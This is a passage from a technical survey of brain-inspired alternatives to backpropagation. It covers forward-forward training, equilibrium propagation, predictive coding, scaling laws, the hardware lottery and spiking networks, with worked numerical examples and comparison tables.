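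Chen used a small random network to label artificial inputs, then trained both kinds of network to reproduce the labels. Forward-forward was 0.2 points behind with 5 classes but 2 points ahead with 50. On photographs, it fell further behind when there were more classes. In the version Chen used for the main comparison, it trailed by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

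Chen's explanation is that extra classes only add outputs in the artificial task, but in photographs they also require finer distinctions, such as telling one kind of tree from another. CIFAR-100 can be used to check this because each photograph has both a fine label and one of 20 broader ones. On the same images, forward-forward was 8.0 points behind with the broad labels and 11.4 with the fine ones. This result is suggestive at best, because neither network had finished learning, and longer training shrank the fine-label gap by more than the 3.4-point difference.

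With larger photographs, of 224 by 224 pixels, Chen's method reached only 49.4% accuracy on a 100-class portion of ImageNet. Chen compares this with 75.6% for a different, more capable network trained by backpropagation without labels. The paper's table also lists another forward-forward method, released within months of Chen's submission, that reached 73.0% on the same classes.

The memory saving was also disappointing. On a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes, Chen's method used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second when Chen split each batch in half and added up the corrections, a standard technique.

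### Moving targets and layers that grow alike

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, looked for the cause of the gap and proposed two mechanisms.

One problem is that all the layers learn at once. Whenever a layer changes its weights, it also changes the input to the layer above, which has just adjusted to the old input. Wu and colleagues prove that the average loss falls quickly at first, to within a certain distance of the best each layer could do. That distance can grow exponentially with how strongly the layers amplify changes.

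The proof applies to networks in which each of L layers adds a small correction, scaled by 1/L, to the signal. It also assumes that activities stay bounded, that the goodness function is smooth, that the examples start out sufficiently distinct to the learning rule, and that a layer's loss is not too sensitive to changes in the layers below. The result holds only while the weights stay near their starting values, which is most realistic for very wide networks. The proof gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so it doesn't show that any error must remain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a simulation with 2 to 16 layers, where the loss fell steadily for about 1,000 steps and then slowed at a level that depended on depth.

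The other mechanism is a loss of variety in the layers' responses. Under certain conditions, the similarity between a layer's responses to any two inputs approaches 1 exponentially as depth increases, until the layer responds in nearly the same way to everything. The learning signals then become alike too, and extra layers add almost nothing. Backpropagation avoids this because the error from the output still differs between two images that need different answers, even if a middle layer responds to both in nearly the same way.

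This proof needs stronger assumptions. It treats the weights of successive layers as independent random draws from one distribution, which isn't true of trained weights, and it applies only once the responses are already fairly similar. The matching result for backpropagation assumes that the upper layers carry errors down in almost the same way for every input, which Wu and colleagues call a strong assumption. They found that it held better in deeper networks, but they only measured this in untrained networks with random inputs. The theorems make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that forward-forward training produces it.

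The experiments are more persuasive, especially one in which Wu and colleagues varied how local the learning was. They divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and propagated errors back within each block but not between blocks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Variety of learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward, 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| Forward-forward, 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
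| Forward-forward, 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| Forward-forward, 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| Forward-forward, 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| Forward-forward, 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

*From Wu and colleagues. The last column is the effective number of independent directions in the signals a layer receives, averaged over layers.*

Strictly local learning was 33 points behind ordinary backpropagation. Passing errors through all 12 layers while keeping the forward-forward objective recovered 26 of those points. The other 7 presumably come from the objective, which trains the network only to tell true examples from false ones. In a separate test with a smaller network, the researchers spread each weight change evenly over all available directions. This raised forward-forward from 47% to 58% but left it 21 points behind backpropagation,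 so the lack of variety in weight changes explains only part of the gap.

Forward-forward methods based on goodness scored between 31% and 42% on CIFAR-10 in Wu and colleagues' deeper networks, compared with 91.8% for Chen's convolutional version. The gap is probably due mainly to what each layer learns to do. Each layer in Chen's version receives the correct class and learns to predict it through a fixed random readout, which gives the layer far more information than a true-or-false signal. Wu and colleagues tested similar methods, which they classify as local supervised learning, and found them only 5 to 8 points behind backpropagation. The high recent scores are therefore due in large part to giving each layer the correct class.

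The gap was wider still in language models. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on web text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word, so lower is better. As the models grew from 7 million to 124 million weights, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation and from 516 to 258 with forward-forward, with no improvement in forward-forward from the last increase in size. The version that gives each layer the answer did much better, reaching 42 for the largest model, but the ratio of its perplexity to backpropagation's rose with size, from 1.2 to 1.5.

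These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend is a reason not to spend money on a large one. In *Beyond Backpropagation*, Zhao (2026) explores another alternative to backpropagation, which makes random changes to a network and keeps those that don't increase the loss. Zhao observes that forward-forward has so far been unable to challenge backpropagation's dominance.

### Equilibrium propagation

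Bartunov and colleagues had left out rules that depend on settling, which they thought was too slow for a brain. One of these rules, equilibrium propagation, has since produced the best results of any rule described here. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2017 for networks that settle into the state with the lowest energy, E, a number calculated from the network's activities and weights.

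1. **Settle freely.** With the input fixed, the activities change until E stops falling. The output units then hold the network's answer.
2. **Nudge.** The procedure adds βC to the energy, where C is the error at the output and β a small number, and the network settles again. The output moves slightly towards the right answer, and the disturbance spreads to the hidden units.
3. **Nudge the other way.** It repeats this with −β, which moves the output slightly away from the right answer.
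4. **Compare.** Each weight changes according to the difference between the two nudged states, using only signals at its own two ends.

A network with one weight is enough to check the arithmetic. The input is 1, the weight is 0.8 and the target is 1. The output h has energy ½(h − 0.8)², so it settles at 0.8, and its error is ½(h − 1)². Adding β times the error to the energy nudges the output to 0.818 when β = 0.1 and to 0.778 when β = −0.1. The difference between these outputs, divided by 2β, gives a correction of 0.202. Backpropagation gives 0.2, while using only the first nudge gives a less accurate 0.182. As β shrinks, the correction approaches backpropagation's.

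For years, researchers tested equilibrium propagation on nothing harder than ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) used full-size photographs and a ten-layer convolutional network, with an energy function borrowed from predictive coding. The network's top-5 error was 13.2%, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation, and its top-1 error was 33.8%, compared with 32.4%. These gaps are far smaller than in 2018, when the learning rules Bartunov tested on ImageNet failed almost completely, though unlike Bartunov's networks, this one shared weights between positions.

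Networks of this kind usually learn with the output fixed at the right answer or part of the way towards it. Kerjan and colleagues compared this with nudging the output through an error function of their choice. It made hardly any difference on CIFAR-100, but on the shrunken ImageNet, nudging with the error function that most classifiers use was clearly better.

In October 2026, *POTENTIALEP* (Gower, 2026) also used equilibrium propagation to train an image generator. Its network has 50 million weights and assigns a number to any picture, lower for realistic ones. To generate a picture, it starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the number. Earlier generators trained by equilibrium propagation had produced nothing more complex than MNIST digits. Gower's produced CIFAR-10 images with a Fréchet inception distance of 3.64, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation. This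 score measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, and Gower could not reliably distinguish scores less than about 0.2 apart. The weight changes from the two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction.

The result comes from one training run for each method. In the second stage of training, the network also needed sample pictures of its own. Producing them by settling would have taken too much computing, so Gower generated them with an ordinary feedforward copy of the network. None of the weight corrections came from this copy.

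In both successes, errors travel down through the same weights that carry signals up as the network settles, so the weight transport problem remains. Feedback alignment and target propagation removed the matching weights, forward-forward removed the errors from above, and all three fell further behind backpropagation as tasks became harder. Equilibrium propagation does well largely because it calculates nearly the same corrections as backpropagation. This also limits its appeal to anyone with ordinary equipment, because on a graphics card each of Gower's training steps took about sixteen times as much computation as a backpropagation step and produced pictures of the same quality.

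## Scale, chips and software, 2017 to 2026

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the same year as the first capsule results. They built it for translation, and it became the standard architecture for large language models. They wanted to avoid a limit of recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which compute their state at each word from their state at the previous word. A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the first 49, however many processors are free.

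A transformer handles all the words of a passage at once during training, using self-attention.

1. **Project.** The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the word a query, a key and a value.
2. **Compare.** It takes the scalar product of each query with each key, which gives a score for every pair of words.
3. **Mix.** It converts each word's scores into shares that sum to 1 and adds up the values in those proportions. The result is the word's new vector.

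Nearly all of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of many small multiplications and additions. Most of these don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues considered another kind of attention that takes a similar amount of computation in theory, but dot-product attention was much faster in practice because it could use matrix multiplication code that programmers had already optimised.

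For a 50-word sentence and vectors of 512 numbers, the amount of arithmetic in a self-attention layer is proportional to 50² × 512, or 1.3 million, and in a recurrent layer to 50 × 512², or 13 million. Beyond 512 words the recurrent layer needs less arithmetic, but it still has to process the words one at a time.

The larger of the two main transformers trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on an English-to-German translation test that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and took more than three times as much computation to train.

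### Scaling laws

Researchers soon found that transformers improved with size in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. With enough data, doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%. Using ten times as much computation, divided well between model size and data, cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words.

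The best-known law came from DeepMind in 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and used the results to choose the size and training data of a larger one, called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected its constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here L is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. The first term, 1.8172, is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the law predicts the loss achievable with a given amount of computation.

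| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computation | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.33 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10 | 0.238 | 0.234 | 2.29 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |

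*Calculated from the corrected law of Besiroglu and colleagues.*

A laboratory with ten times the computation does best to increase model size and training data together. With a hundred times the computation, the loss falls from 2.53 to 2.13, equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from about 12.6 equally likely candidates to 8.4. This improvement is expensive, but the laboratory can roughly predict it before spending the money.

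These laws are less certain than their precise constants suggest. Hoffmann's fitting program stopped too early, and the resulting constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight. The team's other methods gave about 20, which is also roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read their 240 data points off a published graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a description of the range and set-up tested, because the slope can change in others.

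Still, scaling laws have accurately predicted the results of training runs much larger than those they were fitted to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's full training run began, the company used the law to accurately predict the model's final loss.

### Choosing between a known method and an untested one

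A laboratory with a large budget can therefore estimate the gain from a bigger transformer from a few cheap runs. Nobody has a comparable scaling curve for capsule networks or RCN, so a laboratory would first have to pay to produce one and to do the tuning that transformers have already had. Its managers can prefer the transformer's modest, known gain to an unknown one without believing that the alternative is worse.

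Suppose a training run costs 100 units, and a new architecture has a one in ten chance of halving that. The expected saving is 5 units per run, so spending 10 units to test the architecture isn't worthwhile for a laboratory that will train only one model. Over twenty runs the expected saving is 100 units, and the test looks worthwhile. But competitors may copy the new method if it works, and meanwhile they will have spent their own money on larger transformers. A laboratory has the strongest reason to choose the known method, with its predictable returns, when it is in a hurry.

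Small trials can also badly understate an architecture's advantage at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million weights and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

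Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than others at small scale but better at large scale. Some brain-inspired methods could be among them, though tests of feedback alignment and forward-forward give little encouragement, since both fell further behind as tasks became harder. But Gundlach and colleagues also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they warn that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and hardly any brain-inspired method has had that much work.

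### Does "The Bitter Lesson" apply to the brain?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), defended the preference for scale on historical grounds. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but research projects usually end too soon to benefit, so researchers build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first but later holds back progress.

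Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers had tried to capture how good players understand a position, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In vision, researchers had designed programs around edges and simple solid shapes, and deep networks replaced those programs.

Sutton's argument leaves room for copying how the brain learns. He warned that programs built around "how we think we think" eventually fall behind, but his target was the contents of minds, such as ready-made ideas about space, objects and symmetry, rather than how neurons learn. He wanted researchers to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". A local learning rule could be one of those, since it contains no knowledge of chess or cats. A network that learns by predicting its input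 also starts without such knowledge.

The lesson applies more strongly to RCN, because its designers decided in advance that objects have contours and surfaces, and how the two should interact. It applies less clearly to capsule networks, whose designers built in parts, wholes and viewpoints but let the network learn which parts there are. Sutton accepted convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", though convolution is also a built-in assumption about images, inspired by the visual cortex, and his essay gives no rule for how much structure is too much.

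A method that passes this test must still improve as computing grows, and several brain-inspired methods have not. The first HTM, for example, stored more and more patterns as its training set grew. These failures are evidence against the particular methods, wherever their ideas came from. The essay also relies on a handful of past cases, all chosen to support its point, so it can't rule out that the next general method will come from neuroscience.

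The main objection to judging ideas by how well they have scaled is that a method can only use the hardware that somebody has built. The winning chess program, as Sutton mentioned in passing, used special hardware.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was deep learning. Researchers had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication, and moving data to and from memory slowed them further. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the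 same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited programs based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker argued that specialised chips have made it harder to pursue unconventional ideas. A new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so its makers needed a use that would last more than three years. Matrix multiplication was likely to meet that requirement because so many commercial systems depended on it. An idea with no commercial use yet had little chance of getting its own chip, which made it less likely to find a use.

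Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google ran into this problem while working on capsule networks. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), they reported that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's own accelerators, where almost all machine-learning research takes place. Software for these chips relies on a small set of kernels, which are routines that specialists have tuned by hand for common operations such as ordinary convolution. Capsules add extra dimensions that the standard kernels don't handle.

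One way round this was to use tools that generated new kernels automatically, but they worked only on small pieces of code. When Barham and Isard tried an ordinary convolution, the generated kernel was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. One tool took about 17 minutes to produce a capsule kernel that beat a hand-tuned version, but a whole network can need many kernels, and each works best with its data arranged in a particular way. It was easier and faster to rewrite the capsule operations in terms of standard ones, although this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

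*Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) also found that capsule networks used GPUs inefficiently. It traced the problem to routing, which produces huge numbers of intermediate values, and proposed hardware that would do the routing inside the memory.

### Worse idea or wrong chip?

Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But a digital chip determines how long a calculation takes and how much energy it uses, not its result, apart from small rounding differences. So if two networks train on the same examples for the same number of steps and one is much less accurate, running that network faster won't by itself improve its accuracy.

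Barham and Isard's account therefore explains why capsule experiments were slow, and probably why many were small. It doesn't explain why capsules in the upper layers stopped working, or why Mitterreiter's team got better accuracy by replacing routing with fixed, equal shares. Those faults would appear on any chip. The local learning rules that couldn't fit their training photographs in 2018 would also have failed on different hardware.

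Equilibrium propagation is a more plausible case of a method held back by unsuitable chips. Gower's image generator, which was trained with it, produced pictures about as good as those from backpropagation. Its main drawback was that it needed sixteen times as much computation, because the network had to settle into a stable state. Hardware that settled efficiently could avoid much of that extra computation.

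To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train both methods at several sizes and compare their accuracy, ignoring running time. If the new method matched or beat the ordinary one as size increased, they could build or simulate a chip for it and measure its energy use, including the energy used to move data. They should compare that figure with the energy use of the best ordinary network on the chip that suits it best. Convolutional networks would have passed the accuracy test before GPUs arrived, because they held the record on MNIST and read cheques even on slow machines. A brain-inspired method held back by its hardware should also show an advantage on some small problem, although the LSTM comparison shows that the advantage may look modest at first.

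### Spiking networks as a test case

Spiking networks offer the best chance to try this, because chips designed for them have existed for years. A spiking neuron keeps a running total that leaks over time. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection, and when the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets to zero. Suppose the total halves at every time step, the threshold is 1, and a spike arrives at every step through a connection with weight 0.6. The total is 0.6 after one step, 0.9 after two (half of 0.6, plus 0.6) and 1.05 after three, when the neuron fires.

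An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight. A spike is either present or absent, so a neuromorphic chip only has to add the weight when a spike arrives, and can skip the work when none does. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester described two principles behind these chips to Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*: processors sleep until a spike arrives, and the chip stores information close to where it uses it, which saves the energy of moving data to and from a separate memory. Rhodes added that this design limits the kinds of algorithm that can run on the chip, so neuromorphic hardware, too, favors some algorithms over others.

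Spiking networks have nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary networks of moderate size at classifying photographs. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports that spiking transformers improved on ImageNet from 74.8%, with Spikformer, to more than 80%. In *Spiking Local Interaction and Adaptive Complementary Fusion for Spiking Transformer* (2026), a model with 54 million weights reached 84.4%. An ordinary transformer from 2021 with 87 million weights scored 81.8%, or 83.1% with larger images. However, that transformer was already five years old, and much larger ordinary networks had passed 90%.

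Language has been harder for spiking networks. *Closing the Theory-Practice Gap in Spiking Transformers via Effective Dimension* (2026) reports that a spiking version of the language model BERT correctly classified 87.8% of sentences as positive or negative, compared with 92.4% for the original. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights as the first large language model to use all-or-nothing spikes and be trained from scratch, and presents it mainly as proof that such models are feasible.

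Larger spiking language models started as ordinary language models. *SpikingBrain* (2025) introduced models with 7 and 76 billion weights that matched many open transformers after training on less than 2% as much data. They needed so little because the team converted existing language models and then continued training them, so the result provides little evidence about whether a spiking network could have learned as much from scratch. The team used GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, showing that large models can be trained without the usual NVIDIA hardware.

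**Energy.** *ShiftLIF* (2026) gives a simple formula for the energy that a spiking layer uses:

energy = T × s × (cost of adding + cost of moving the spike + cost of fetching the weight)

T is the number of time steps the network takes to process one input, and s is the share of neurons that fire at each step. With 4 steps and a firing rate of 10%, the network uses each connection an average of 0.4 times per input, compared with once in an ordinary network. With 16 steps, the average rises to 1.6, so taking many steps can cancel the benefit of sparse firing.

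The energy saving also depends on which ordinary network the spiking network is compared with. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared each spiking network with a quantised network, an ordinary network that uses rounded numbers to carry the same information in fewer bits and runs on conventional chips. For example, a spiking neuron can fire between zero and seven times in seven time steps, and an ordinary unit can store those eight possible values in three bits.

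Yan's team counted the energy for moving data as well as for arithmetic. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the spiking network used less energy than the quantised network only under strict conditions, such as a firing rate below 6.4% over 5 to 10 steps. Otherwise the quantised network used less, partly because its memory use was more regular.

Other papers also find that spiking networks save energy only under certain conditions. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites evidence that on digital chips the savings come mainly from neurons staying silent, and hardly at all from replacing multiplication with addition. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) finds that which type of network uses less energy depends on the network's width and depth as well as its firing rate. Real models may be close to the break-even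 point. In *LongSpike* (2026), a model for long sequences had an average firing rate of 6.46% on a text task, and the paper describes its energy figures as a theoretical substitute for measurements on a chip.

The most favourable detailed comparison is a simulation in *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026). It simulated two standard image networks on an accelerator for ordinary networks and their spiking versions on an accelerator for spikes, with similar processing units at the same clock speed. The spiking versions used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 time steps, and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with 4. These results are better than Yan's limits would suggest, perhaps because the two studies used different baselines and assumed different chips. The savings are still far smaller than the 40-fold saving for the smaller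 SpikingBrain model, which *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) labels theoretical.

Spiking chips look most useful where very little happens most of the time. In August 2026 Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* described a chip modelled on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. The chip ignores routine signals and responds to unexpected ones. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat. This design could benefit a monitor that a patient wears all day much more than a data centre that is always busy.

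The results for spiking networks thus partly support the hardware lottery idea. On suitable chips these networks can save energy, which a test on GPUs alone would miss. But in careful comparisons the savings are at most a few-fold, and engineers can get some of them by rounding the numbers in an ordinary network. The most accurate spiking networks also use the transformer's architecture and learn by backpropagation, so their success is little evidence for a different way of learning.

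### The mainstream record by late 2026

Meanwhile, ordinary deep networks kept improving. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*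 (2026).

Larger training runs were only part of the reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved them as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. That improvement also built on existing transformers, and a laboratory using a different architecture would have had to reproduce it.

Vision remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Rao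 and Ballard, George and Hinton all began with vision, so it is an obvious place to test a brain-inspired design. The exam doesn't show whether feedback or prediction would correct the errors, but it identifies current errors that such a design could target and that scale has not yet removed.

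## Predictive coding as a way to train networks, 2016 to 2024

Deep learning researchers first adopted Rao and Ballard's idea of passing prediction errors up a hierarchy, but not the way their model learned. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, described PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. They wanted a network that could learn about objects without labels, and reasoned that predicting how a scene will change requires some knowledge of the objects in it.

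Each layer of PredNet predicts its own input. The network subtracts the prediction from the input and sends only the difference to the next layer, which tries to predict that difference. A layer bases its predictions on its memory of earlier frames and a signal from the layer above.

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on about 41,000 frames filmed from a car in Germany and tested it on films from a car in Los Angeles. Its mean squared error in predicting the next frame was 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for simply repeating the last frame. A control network with the same layout, which passed activities upwards instead of errors, had a mean squared error of 0.00367. Passing errors upwards therefore reduced the mean squared error by about 15%, and by a similar amount with four other choices of network size. A simple readout of PredNet's internal activity, trained on 25,000 labelled examples,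 also estimated a car's steering angle with about half the squared error of a convolutional network trained on 396,000, although that network saw only one frame at a time.

But PredNet learned by backpropagation, and for each frame it passed signals once down the network and once up, without repeating the passes until the activity settled. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, questioned whether this was predictive coding. In a predictive coding hierarchy, each layer should reduce its own error, and the errors should shrink towards the top as the lower layers account for more of the input. In PredNet the errors grew towards the top. It also predicted best when training reduced only the error in the lowest layer, as Lotter and colleagues had already found. Rane and colleagues concluded that the lowest layer made the predictions, while the other layers worked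 together as an ordinary deep network that supplied it with context.

They also tested PredNet on 220,000 short videos of people doing things such as putting an object on a table or pretending to. It often copied the last frame, or blurred the moving part when several futures were possible. A version with an added classifier named the right action out of 174 in 28.2% of the videos, compared with 11.5% for the dataset's original baseline and 51.4% for the best published result. PredNet is good evidence that passing errors upwards can help a network predict video, but it doesn't show whether predictive coding can replace backpropagation.

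### How a predictive coding network learns

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz at Oxford did the reverse of what PredNet's designers had done. They kept the ordinary layers of a deep network and changed how it learned. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted Rao and Ballard's model to training with labels. In its simplest form, the network reduces an energy, F, which is half the sum of its squared prediction errors:

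F = ½ Σ (xₗ − μₗ)², where μₗ = Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)

Here xₗ stands for the activities in layer l, and μₗ for the previous layer's prediction of them, computed using the weights Wₗ and a non-linear function f. The sum covers every unit after the input. The difference eₗ = xₗ − μₗ is the layer's prediction error.

1. **Predict.** The input passes through the layers as in an ordinary network. Every unit takes the value that the previous layer predicts, so all the errors are zero.
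2. **Clamp.** The procedure holds the input where it is and fixes the output units at the right answer. An error appears at the output.
3. **Settle.** Each hidden layer changes its activities by γ × (−eₗ + f′(xₗ) Wₗ₊₁ᵀ eₗ₊₁), where γ is the step size and f′ the slope of f. The first term pulls a unit back towards the value predicted for it. The second pushes it towards a value that would predict the next layer better. The hidden layers repeat this until the activities stop changing, or for a fixed number of steps.
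4. **Learn.** Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end times the signal from its lower end, eₗ f(xₗ₋₁).

A network with one unit in each layer and no non-linear function shows how predictive coding differs from backpropagation. The input is 1, both weights are 1 and the target is 2. At first the hidden unit and the output are both 1. Holding the output at 2 creates an error of 1 there. With a step size of 0.25, the hidden unit then rises to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, and eventually settles at 1.5. This is 0.5 above the value predicted from the input and 0.5 below the value needed to produce the target, so the original error of 1 is split evenly between the two layers. The lower weight's correction is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the upper weight's is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Backpropagation leaves the hidden unit at 1 and gives both weights a correction of 1.

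After training, the output is no longer held fixed, and the network settles into exactly the activities that an ordinary network with the same weights would have. Engineers can therefore skip settling and get the answer from a single forward pass. For classifying pictures, this also means that predictive coding can improve on backpropagation only by finding better weights or by finding them more efficiently.

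Calling this a model of the cortex requires some care, because the image predicts the label, whereas in Rao and Ballard's network higher levels predicted the image. Whittington and Bogacz suggested that their network could represent the route from the brain's association areas to the sense that receives the answer, such as hearing when a child learns the sounds of letters. In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, Umais Zahid and colleagues at Huawei report that networks with the original direction of prediction have not exceeded 80% accuracy on MNIST when trained to both classify and generate digits. The version that competes with backpropagation therefore lacks the top-down prediction of the senses that made the theory attractive to neuroscientists.

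Settling also uses each weight in both directions, which looks like the weight transport problem. Zahid and colleagues consider it a milder difficulty. The connections in the two directions run between the same pair of units and have access to the same two signals, so a Hebbian rule would change both by the same amount and keep them equal if they started equal.

### When the weight changes match backpropagation's

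Whittington and Bogacz wanted to show that a brain could do something close to backpropagation, so they looked for conditions under which predictive coding and backpropagation agree. The two methods make different corrections because settling in predictive coding moves the hidden activities away from their original values. If the network's answer is already nearly right, these activities hardly move and the corrections are nearly the same.

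The hidden units also barely move if the output has little influence on them. Whittington and Bogacz reduced that influence by dividing the output error by a large variance, and they raised the learning rate to compensate. With a variance of 100, the hidden unit in the example settles at 1.01 instead of 1.5.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley used another method in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020). They let the activities settle but kept all the predictions fixed at their values from the forward pass. In the example, the hidden unit then rises to 2, so its error is 1, as in backpropagation.

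| Method | Hidden unit after settling | Correction to lower weight | Correction to upper weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 (no settling) | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive coding | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Predictive coding, frozen predictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Corrections for the example with input 1, both weights 1 and target 2. The row for variance 100 includes the higher learning rate.*

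Whittington and Bogacz trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, letting them settle for 20 steps before each weight change. With a variance of either 1 or 100, predictive coding reached an error of 1.7% to 1.8% on held-out digits, the same as backpropagation. Predictive coding therefore didn't have to match backpropagation's corrections exactly to perform as well, at least on an easy task. Millidge and colleagues applied their method to three standard kinds of network, including an LSTM, and found that settling converged quickly on backpropagation's corrections. They acknowledged that their networks were fairly small and scored below the best networks of the time.

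In 2020, Yuhang Song, Bogacz and others made predictive coding match backpropagation exactly by using a step size of 1 and updating each layer's weights at the step when the error first reached that layer. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) extended this line of work to equilibrium propagation and a related method.

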